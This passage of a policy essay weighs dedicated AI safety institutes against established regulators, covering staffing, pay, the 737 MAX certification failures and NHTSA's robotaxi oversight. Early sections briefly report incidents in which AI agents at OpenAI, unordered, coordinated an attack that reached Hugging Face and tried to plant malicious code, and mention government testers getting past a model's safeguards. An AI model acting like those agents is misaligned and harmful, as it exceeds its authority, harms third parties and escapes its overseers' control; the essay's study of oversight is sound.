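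The institute accepted that AI has "no perfect analogue". In its briefing, it described the extreme risks on the agenda at Bletchley Park, including loss of control, as hypothetical. That is now out of date for loss of control, because the July incidents were real but limited cases of it. They were still far from catastrophic, and the institute's broader point that most people encounter AI through ordinary services remains true.

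Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If so, the leading developers, however careful, cannot keep dangerous abilities from everyone who might misuse them. They therefore want many kinds of defence in addition to alignment (making models reliably act as people intend). They argue that societal resilience is the most neglected kind and should become central.

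Resilience is practical because defenders don't need to know who or what is attacking. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a hostile state or a stray AI agent. The attempt in July to plant malicious code failed partly for this reason. The maintainer checked the code as a careful maintainer would check any stranger's, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI later advised businesses to use standard cyber security measures and the free warning service of the National Cyber Security Centre, an established agency.

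But AISI also noted that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agents at OpenAI did get into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. Good defences also don't show why an agent attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. A hospital's security team or a software maintainer could not do that research.

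The claim that resilience is neglected also needs some care. Kapoor and colleagues made it while announcing STABL, their new non-profit, whose research will include resilience. Most of the money for protection in Britain's October package went to resilience. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform existing institutions and think new ones matter too, so a funder could accept their whole argument and still set up a new body.

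### Where American AI policy has paid attention

If existing tools were enough, one might expect US policy documents to cover the sectors most exposed to AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recorded whether each document mentioned any of 14 sectors and 24 risks, and in how much detail. The study then compared the results with 272 experts' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable each sector was to each risk.

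Finance had the widest gap between how vulnerable the experts rated it and how many documents mentioned it. Their median rating was 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents (14%) mentioned finance. Health care and social assistance, which the experts also considered highly vulnerable, appeared in 170 documents (25%), compared with 415 (61%) for national security. When the researchers also considered how detailed the coverage was, finance and health care had the largest gaps.

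The researchers measured each gap by converting the experts' rating to a number between 0 and 1 and subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mentioned the sector. Finance had the top rating for fraud, which converts to 1, and appeared in 20% of the documents on fraud, so its gap was about 0.8. They combined each sector's 24 gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives extra weight to large gaps and treats too much attention the same as too little, because squaring removes the minus sign. A rating and a share of documents are also different kinds of quantity, so a sector with the top rating would show no gap only if every document on that risk mentioned it, which is neither likely nor desirable. The scores can rank sectors, as the researchers acknowledge, but they can't measure how much regulation is missing.

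The counts for individual risks bear more directly on novelty. The table shows five of the 24, placed in the three groups used here.

| Risk | Group | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is unreliable or not good enough | Familiar hazard | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | Enlarged threat | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Enlarged threat | 112 (16%) | 48 |
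| AI pursuing its own goals | New mechanism | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Interactions between AI agents | New mechanism | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Only one document set out detailed measures for interactions between AI agents. Six months after the last of the documents, hundreds of agents at OpenAI worked together on an attack that nobody had ordered.

The low figures for finance and health care are harder to interpret. The collection leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, and both sectors have many such laws. A bank regulator may write little about AI because existing rules on fraud are good enough, or because nobody there has looked into it. The collection also includes proposals that never became law, and gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. The classification is also uncertain because the team that chose the AI model had compared its output with human reviewers'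 judgements on only six documents. For finance and health care, the study is best used as a list of places to check.

### From a new risk to a new body

The Volkswagen case suggests that an established agency can deal with a new risk if outside researchers supply the knowledge. Supporters of dedicated bodies often overlook this option when they argue that a new risk needs a new organisation. University researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, then used its existing powers against the company. Something similar could work for AI if dedicated researchers discovered how a model misbehaves and an established agency could act on what they found.

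Established agencies also oversee dangerous work that has not yet led to a product. Anderljung and colleagues point out that experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before anyone can test them. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. Oversight during development is therefore not new, and doesn't by itself require a new kind of body.

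However, these powers mostly don't exist for a model like OpenAI's prototype. METR's researchers got access because OpenAI invited them. An air accident investigator can demand the wreckage and maintenance records, but neither METR nor CAISI has a comparable right. Legislators would have to create that right, and could give it to an existing agency or a new one. More funding would not give it to either.

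The case for a separate organisation is stronger when many agencies need the same knowledge. The medicines regulator, the vehicle authority and the bank regulator could each hire a team to study why AI agents deceive people, but they would mostly repeat each other's work. One central team could do the work once and advise them all, provided they took its advice. It might also be easier to protect in a body with no other job, because an agency with a backlog of inspections will be tempted to borrow the team's researchers. But a central team could still be part of an existing agency, as CAISI is part of NIST. Separate bodies and established agencies can also work together at short notice. AISI staff briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day AISI discovered its incident, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

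An agency may need to change even if the risks it handles are familiar. Laws take time to change, and Hung and colleagues found several federal measures that took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. Open-weight models could catch up with the leading closed ones at least three times in that period. An agency may therefore have to meet a much larger threat with the powers it already has. The cyber agency that can help only eight of the forty hospitals that need it already understands the problem well. Research into why AI agents misbehave would do little for the other thirty-two this year, whereas more response staff, or better backups before the attack, would help at once.

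## Where is the expertise, and which kind is harder to add?

Funding either kind of body improves protection only if the body can hire experts in the relevant subject. The cyber agency's response team needs people who understand hospital networks, while a team studying why AI agents misbehave needs people who understand how developers train models. Few people know both subjects well, so any organisation that deals with AI has to choose which kind of expert to hire first and what to teach them.

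Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start with the people established agencies already employ. In *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, they argued in 2024 that it is easier to teach experts in many fields how AI works than to teach AI experts the details of every field. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that takes no positions itself, published the piece.

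Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, found that the powers of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, already cover AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but that its procedures were less ready. The FAA would have to adapt its software checks to systems that keep changing, and pilots would need training for equipment that may not respond the same way twice. The FAA did not appear to employ the AI experts it needed to make these changes, and a certification framework it was developing with NASA was progressing slowly. Corrigan and colleagues still preferred relying on existing regulators to creating a new AI agency, which they expected to take years to fund and staff.

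The comparison is a little unfair to AI experts, because no agency needs one who knows every sector. The FAA would only have to teach its AI experts about aviation, though that might still take longer than teaching its certification engineers about AI. An experienced certification engineer could probably learn the common faults of trained models in a few months, whereas an AI engineer might need years around aircraft to learn which small faults lead to crashes. But that training would prepare the certification engineer only to recognise faults that other people have already described, and finding unknown faults in a new model is closer to research.

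### What it takes to test a new model

Supporters of dedicated bodies mostly have that research in mind. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that governments and developers have to manage some risks in the model itself, and that this takes well-paid technical staff. It cites a test that CAISI, under its original name, published in November 2024. CAISI's staff compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three other models on biology, hacking and software development, and tried to break its safeguards. Using methods that were already public, they got the model to give answers it should have refused to give. The staff could run the test before release because Anthropic had agreed that August to give them access.

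Such tests take more work than asking a model a list of questions. A model's results depend partly on the software tools around it, as IFP points out, so testers have to try different set-ups to find out what it can do. They then read the records to see whether the model solved a problem properly, got there by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. If a team tries four set-ups on each of 50 tasks and runs each combination ten times, it has 2,000 records. Reading only one in twenty still means reading 100, some of them very long.

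Any agency with enough money can rent the computing power for this, but it needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy pointed out that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen was formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Apart from access, all three expect the scarcest resource to be people who can test the most advanced models in a scientifically valid way. More and more of those people work for AI companies.

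### A diagnostic tool and a biological weapon

Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve an AI tool that looks for early cancer in scans. Half the patients in the company's trial had cancer. The tool detected 95% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy patients, so about nine in ten of its positive results were correct. A hospital then uses it to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. It detects 95 of them but also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only about one in eleven of its positive results is correct.

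The tool works as well as it did in the trial. A device assessor has probably seen the same problem with ordinary blood tests. An AI researcher could do the same calculation, but might not know how rare the cancer is among the people the hospital plans to screen, or how much harm an unnecessary biopsy does.

The assessor does need some knowledge of AI. For example, the tool might have learned to recognise the scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients, or the company might replace the underlying model in an update. But a statistician or computer scientist could advise on such problems for a few weeks per product. The regulator also doesn't have to negotiate for access, because a company that wants approval has to supply the evidence.

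Sometimes the obstacle is disagreement about what the law covers rather than a lack of knowledge about AI. David Willetts, who chairs the UK's Regulatory Innovation Office, gives an example in *Promoting growth through regulatory reform* (2026). In June 2025, NHS England sent a letter about software that listens to consultations and writes them up, warning that the medicines regulator treats such software as a medical device even if it only summarises. Willetts says this was "not quite" the regulator's approach. Training in machine learning would not have settled the matter.

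Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon requires a much more varied team. The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team includes machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists. Its summer 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, asks for a PhD in a field such as virology, or equivalent experience, but not a background in machine learning research. The virologist has to tell which of a model's answers are scientifically meaningful and which only sound plausible, and judge whether the practical difficulties of laboratory work would still stop someone who had a good answer.

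One way to measure the danger is to compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Brookings cited a 2024 study by RAND, a US research organisation, which found some evidence that the models of the time made an attack no easier than the internet alone did. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. Somebody has to repeat such studies for each new generation of models, so the work permanently occupies scarce staff.

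| What the task requires | AI diagnostic tool | Biological weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | The disease, the patients and the harm from a wrong result | Pathogens, laboratory practice and the obstacles an attacker would meet |
| Knowledge of AI | Common faults and the effects of updates | How to bring out a model's full ability and get past its safeguards |
| Knowledge of evidence | Clinical trials and diagnostic statistics | Experiments with human participants and expert scoring |
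| Access | The finished product and the company's evidence | The model, preferably before release |
| Computing power | Usually little | Often a lot |
| Secrecy | Mainly commercial | Security clearance and sometimes classified information |

Corrigan and Daniels are therefore right about the diagnostic tool, where the established agency already has the knowledge that takes longest to acquire. They are also partly right about the weapons test, since AISI is hiring a virologist and expects them to learn about AI. But the test also needs people who can get the most out of a model, and a model for them to work on. An established agency would have more trouble adding those than a dedicated body would have adding a virologist.

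However, dedicated bodies can take biologists from established agencies as well as compete with them for AI researchers. AISI's advert lists the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the places where useful candidates may have worked. If one of the laboratory's virologists moved to AISI, Britain would gain an evaluator but no additional virologist.

### What governments can pay

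AISI pays more than most of the British civil service because it adds a technical allowance to the normal salary. At the top level in the 2026 advert, the normal salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the normal salary to a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

An earlier AISI advert, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* by October 2025, has the same £145,000 maximum, made up of a lower salary of £68,770 and a higher allowance of £76,230. When the salary rose by £5,835, AISI cut the allowance by the same amount, so the most senior researchers got a slightly better pension but no rise in total pay.

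| Post or pay scale | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, security post (2026) | £45,505–£51,465 |
| AISI, lowest advertised level (2026) | £65,000–£75,000 |
| AISI, middle level (2026) | £105,000–£115,000 |
| AISI, highest level (2026) | £145,000 |
| Top of the ordinary US federal scale in Washington (2025) | $195,200, or about £145,000 |

AISI's special maximum is thus almost the same as the top of the ordinary American scale. IFP's estimate of about $350,000 per CAISI employee is that $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover running costs, close to NIST's own ratio. At that rate, CAISI's $11.0 million base could pay for at most 31 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at AISI, and nothing would be left for computing or contracts. NIST can pay senior researchers above the normal limit through special scientific posts or jobs exempt from the usual hiring rules, and IFP thinks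 CAISI would have to use these routes to compete with industry.

AI companies can still easily outbid both governments. In 2025 leading American developers often advertised base salaries of $300,000 or more for researchers, plus shares. A researcher on AISI's highest pay could probably double their income by moving to one of them. AISI offers early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product. Some people will accept lower pay for these benefits, though people with large mortgages are probably less likely to.

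Security vetting also rules people out. The virologist needs the highest of the usual British clearances, which typically requires about ten years of residence in the UK. Many of the world's AI researchers have not lived in Britain that long, which a bigger allowance would not change.

### The American cuts of 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for a "national surge" of AI talent into the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The following month his administration began dismissing probationary employees, most of whom had been in their jobs for less than a year or two. Any AI specialists hired in the surge were likely to be among those most at risk.

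It is unclear how many AI specialists left, partly because federal job titles classify them as computer scientists, engineers, statisticians and others. In the best-known case at an established agency, the FDA dismissed some of its medical device staff that February and within days was trying to rehire some of them. A device reviewer who understands both scanners and machine learning takes years to train, so losing even a few could have a disproportionate effect. Such losses also weaken the argument for relying on agencies' existing expertise, which assumes that the experts will stay.

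### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

An established agency can lose control of expertise in its own field without any cuts. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions, based on readings from a single sensor. On both flights those readings were false, and the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought it. MCAS was not AI, but the case has become a warning for anyone who expects sector regulators to oversee complicated software.

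The design assumed that pilots would react correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail, by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move only about one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator, according to a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

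The FAA might have questioned the assumption if its own engineers had studied the system closely, but the law allows it to delegate design checks to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to review, then passed them to Boeing's unit.

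The panel concluded that the FAA's engineers may have lacked the insight to judge the work because they had been so little involved in it. Boeing had also spread its description of MCAS over several documents, so even a diligent reader would have struggled to understand the whole system. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This kind of decline reinforces itself, because an agency that is short of engineers delegates more work, and its remaining engineers then get less practice at judging that work.

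More engineers would have solved only part of the problem. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not report them to the agency. The committee's staff also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The staff's report came from one political party, but the international panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

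Taking the work back has been slow. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It let Boeing issue some of them again from September 2025, with Boeing and FAA staff alternating weeks so the agency could compare results. The FAA (2026) reported similar findings from both over eight months and let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates in July. These certificates cover production, not design faults such as MCAS. The FAA (2026) itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments for the design of the newer 737 MAX-7, which it approved in August after almost a decade of review.

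Dedicated bodies depend on companies too. AISI and CAISI need developers to give them access to models, and they hire from the same small group of researchers as the developers do. A tester who hopes to work for a developer later may be reluctant to write a harsh report about it. AISI does at least run its own tests, so its staff keep the practice that the FAA's engineers lost.

### A common pool for regulators

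If there are too few experts for every agency to have its own, agencies could share them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study for the British government, interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and found that the regulators had many of the same problems. They lacked skills and money, struggled to attract and keep specialists, and didn't coordinate well. The study proposed a hub that would train regulators' staff, build AI tools for them, look for gaps in regulation and help them share specialists. It would be voluntary, politically independent and hosted by a respected AI institution.

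The study's published summary gives no cost, but a small pool need not be expensive. Thirty specialists at £100,000 each would cost about £5.4 million a year if running costs added 80%, as in IFP's American estimate. The £10 million that the government gave regulators in 2024 would have funded such a pool for less than two years. The AI Standards Hub judged that regulators would need more than £10 million, and reported that the Turing Institute was turning its earlier research into a tool regulators could use to assess their own readiness. Regulators would still have to find the people to fill any gaps the tool identified.

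The hub could fail because of low pay. The Alan Turing Institute would be an obvious host, but in a 2026 advert it offered at most £51,465 for a two-year post that required high-level security clearance. AISI's lowest level starts at £65,000. Unless the hub could pay more than its host normally does, its best people might leave for AISI as soon as they were trained.

The pool would also need a rule for when regulators need the same specialist at once, as the medicines and rail regulators might in the week after an accident. If the rule favours whoever pays most, small regulators will lose out, although they need the pool most. If it favours the most urgent case, large regulators may hire their own experts and stop contributing.

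Britain has already tried a more modest kind of sharing. Four regulators, covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, ran a pilot service called the AI and Digital Hub, which answered innovators' questions involving at least two of them. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that the pilot built capacity and strengthened cooperation among the regulators. *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, published by the regulators' joint forum, the DRCF, says they have since launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub. Answering a company's questions about the rules is much easier than testing its model, so the pilot is only weak evidence that a technical pool would work.

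### Borrowed staff and joint tests

Secondments are quicker to arrange than a new hub. American agencies can borrow people from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the aviation study, was on loan to the Defense Department when it came out. Agencies can also lend staff to one another without charge, while continuing to pay their salaries. IFP treats both arrangements as stopgaps for CAISI. A specialist who comes for a year and spends three months learning the job does only nine months of useful work, then leaves with most of the knowledge.

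Borrowing staff from AI companies would bring in the most current knowledge, but also the greatest risk of bias. Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that when only a few companies understand a technology, they can use that knowledge to steer regulation in their favour. The 737 MAX is a fair example of what can follow. A seconded engineer could safely help build testing software that outsiders can inspect, but should not judge their employer's model.

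Joint testing suits biological, chemical and nuclear risks because the US government already employs specialists in them at the energy and homeland security departments. IFP expects CAISI to build such tests with those departments, so CAISI would need to hire fewer people. At IFP's price, ten weapons specialists cost $3.5 million a year wherever they work, so joint testing saves taxpayers money only if those specialists have time to spare. Their own departments may also call them back in an emergency. Much of what they find may be classified, so an FDA reviewer without clearance might never learn that a model inside a medical product had failed a test.

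### Pairing institutions

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a larger partnership in response to an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers under a government regulator. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Nguyen and colleagues thought this could work but worried about companies paying for their own evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their products, and public trust in the ratings collapsed.

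They therefore proposed that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. Pairs of established institutions would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has long experience of classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that specialises in civil and political rights. The two would coordinate evaluators who already work in government, universities and non-profits.

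The proposal addresses two of the shortages. Companies would have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so they could not quietly withdraw either one. Stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships in return for public service would make evaluation a profession that people might stay in. But the scholarships would take years to produce experienced evaluators, and the body would need some from the start.

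Nguyen and colleagues gave no budget. At IFP's price, fifty evaluators would cost about $17.5 million a year, plus the cost of computing and coordination. If a test showed that a model was good at finding security flaws, RAND's staff might want to keep the details secret while their partners wanted to warn the public. Nguyen and colleagues propose settling such disagreements in advance with three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government.

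This pair would combine knowledge of national security and civil rights, but not of medicine or aviation. If its evaluators found that a model tended to lose information from long documents, someone at the FDA would still have to recognise that the lost information might include a patient's allergy.

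## Can established agencies turn more money into protection?

If an FDA reviewer did recognise that danger, the agency could demand the manufacturer's records, send inspectors and, if necessary, ask a court to stop sales of the hospital tool, none of which an AI safety institute could do. Legal powers are one part of institutional capacity, which means the staff, powers, information, money and routines that let a body carry out its mandate effectively. A bigger budget mainly buys staff. It helps much less if the agency has no power over the product, or if its leaders want to spend the money on something else.

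### What the agencies already have

Three British regulators described their powers to MPs and peers on 4 February 2026, in a hearing published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services. It can also ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to them, but had not done so by the time of the hearing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was about to gain powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. Using outside experts could ease the shortage of specialists, because the ICO would not have to employ everyone who examines a model for it.

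The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can also help people go to court. It supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because face recognition software did not recognise him. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said he could not have afforded the case alone.

An agency takes longer to build up information and contacts than to gain legal powers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) receives complaints from car owners and crash reports from manufacturers. Most companies in its scheme for automated vehicles also contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly serious crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. A new body would have to develop that kind of relationship with companies, though closeness to a manufacturer can also cause problems, as it did with the 737 MAX.

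### Britain's £10 million

In February 2024, the British government offered a small sum, £10 million, to prepare regulators for AI and improve their skills, and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April, according to the government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*.

That May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, particularly compared with the British revenues of leading AI developers. Revenue is a poor measure of what regulators need, because their costs depend on how many products they have to check and how hard those products are to check. But dividing the sum among the regulators supports the MPs' conclusion. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch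 on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). An equal split would have given each about £770,000, enough to employ four specialists for about a year at £180,000 each, including running costs.

The committee was concerned about regulators' powers as well as their funding. It supported regulation by sector, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if any regulator turned out to lack the powers it needed.

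It is hard to trace what the £10 million bought. In September 2025 ministers announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability, but the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* does not link this to the £10 million. If the £2.7 million was part of that sum, it accounts for about a quarter of it.

The £2.7 million was meant to help regulators streamline their rules and bring new products to market faster, a different purpose from the one the MPs had in mind. The energy, aviation and nuclear regulators were among those due to receive support, and Electronic Specifier's *£2.7m government fund to support streamlining AI* described the money as a way for regulators to pilot their own AI systems. Another £800,000, from the AI Capability Fund of the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, went to the forum that links four digital regulators, for an online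 library of rules for innovators (DRCF, 2025). Using AI to read applications faster may free some of a regulator's staff for inspections, but a library of rules won't help inspectors find faulty models.

A growth objective can pull a regulator away from safety. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It concluded that giving regulators secondary duties to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit. It also found that monitoring of products already on sale had worked poorly in some sectors, and that better funding could improve it. A funder who wants more protection should therefore specify what the money is for, and monitoring is a good candidate.

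### What three regulators told Parliament

At the February 2026 hearing, only the EHRC came close to saying that lack of resources was the greatest hurdle, although Computer Weekly's headline described it that way. Stephenson told the committee that the government had set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum for its legal duties, and had kept it there since, with a small rise expected in the coming year. She said this amounted to a 35% cut in real terms, while the EHRC had taken on extra duties such as enforcing gender pay gap reporting. On biased AI, she said the problem was more about capacity than powers.

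Reversing a 35% loss would take a budget of about £26 million a year, an increase of £9 million. The government had said it would discuss regulators' future AI needs with them before its 2025 spending review, but Stephenson said nobody had done so with the EHRC.

Ofcom's position was almost the reverse. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said the biggest challenge was the pace of change, and that Ofcom was "resourced to meet" it. It employed about 100 technology experts, possibly including the roughly 60 AI and machine learning specialists he also mentioned. But its legal powers were limited. Some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely under its online safety powers, and it had no powers over the underlying models. Breeze said this made its work with AISI particularly useful.

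William Malcolm of the ICO said it could always do more with more money but had the powers it needed where personal data was involved. Even there, the law can be hard to apply. For example, people have a right to ask companies to delete their data, but a developer can't simply delete one person's data from a trained model, so the ICO has to decide which filters or blocks are good enough. Malcolm accepted that the regulation of models in general was an open question.

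Baroness Chakrabarti then asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product before launch. Stephenson and Malcolm said no, although companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data. The transcript records no answer from Ofcom, but Computer Weekly listed it among the regulators without this power, and the Online Safety Act contains no general approval scheme. Chakrabarti thought medicines regulation was a better model, since no developed country would do without it. Breeze replied that AI might be closer to electricity, which governments regulate mostly through its uses.

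Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly before doing anything else, but she also gave an example of where they might not be enough. The tax authority had used data to look for parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and 63% of those it identified had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come back over the Irish land border. Health care regulators could look for this kind of error before it harmed patients, but social security is less well regulated, so more money for the medicines regulator would not help those parents.

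### Robotaxis and the US road safety agency

An agency can use existing powers to oversee new technology, as NHTSA has done with automated driving. Before 2021, manufacturers' routine reports to NHTSA did not identify which vehicles had automated driving. Companies sent these reports only once a quarter, and only when someone had alleged a defect. But vehicle safety law lets NHTSA order anyone to file reports or answer its questions. In 2021, without needing a new law from Congress, it used this power to make companies report crashes in which an automated system was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

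NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, gives the current rules. They apply to 106 companies.

| Type of system | Crashes that companies must report | Deadline | Reports expected a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver stays engaged | Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | 3,704 |
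| Self-driving | The same, and any crash after which a vehicle needs towing | Five days | 2,810 |
| Self-driving | Certain less serious crashes, for example with damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | 2,615 |

Updates to earlier reports bring the expected total to 9,574 a year. NHTSA publishes the data every month, leaving out personal information and anything companies claim as business secrets.

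Companies don't have to include mileage in their crash reports to NHTSA, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. If one company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 40 in 5 million, the second has four times the crash rate but looks safer in the published table. NHTSA can ask for mileage during an investigation. It compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but doesn't verify every one.

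The reports also don't cover illegal manoeuvres that hit nobody, because NHTSA's definition of a crash requires a physical impact. Several recent problems with robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were of roughly that kind. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 9 November NHTSA began examining how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in 2025, and NHTSA was now questioning whether that recall had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

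Three weeks later, Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recalls addressed vehicles entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The first problem sounds much like the one in June, so the earlier repair may have been incomplete.

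A software recall can be very quick, since a company can send the repair to its whole fleet without calling in any vehicles, but the repair is hard to check. An inspector can check a new brake hose by looking at it. To check a repair to driving software, NHTSA's staff have to find out how thousands of vehicles now behave around different kinds of buses, in rain, at dusk or with a police officer in the road. That work takes engineers, and NHTSA has been losing staff.

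NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported in July that the agency was losing more than a quarter of its staff. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had cut no safety-critical employees. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives the latest figures in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one.

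| | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 782 | 590 | 544 |
| Main vehicle safety account | $223.0m | $200.0m | $211.9m |
| Of which, enforcement programmes | $19.3m | $15.7m | Not listed separately |

The request would leave NHTSA with 30% fewer staff than in 2025. The table doesn't show how many of the lost jobs involved investigating defects, and some may have involved running grants for seat belt and drink-driving campaigns. The department is also moving IT, procurement and personnel work into a shared office, but little of the money for that work was due to move before late in fiscal 2026, so the reorganisation probably explains little of that year's fall in staff.

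More money does not always mean more inspectors. In the 2027 column, the vehicle safety account would grow by $11.9 million, while the staff it pays for would fall from 390 to 368. Its payments for the department's shared services would rise by $36.8 million, about three times the increase in the whole account. Some of that money would cover work NHTSA used to pay for directly, but none of it is obviously for checking robotaxis.

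More staff could still make a difference. NHTSA used to require reports of the most serious crashes within a day, but relaxed this to five days, partly because it often did not follow up for several days anyway. If its engineers followed up on one in twenty of the roughly 9,100 crashes it expects to hear about each year, and spent 40 hours on each, the work would take about 18,000 hours, or eleven full-time people. Even at IFP's high figure of $350,000 per person, they would cost less than $4 million a year.

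Hiring more engineers would not let NHTSA approve new cars before they go on sale, because US law leaves manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable federal standard, and began commercial service with a few of them in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to examine the evidence for the certification and how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. NHTSA deserves credit for acting quickly, but passengers were already riding in the cars.

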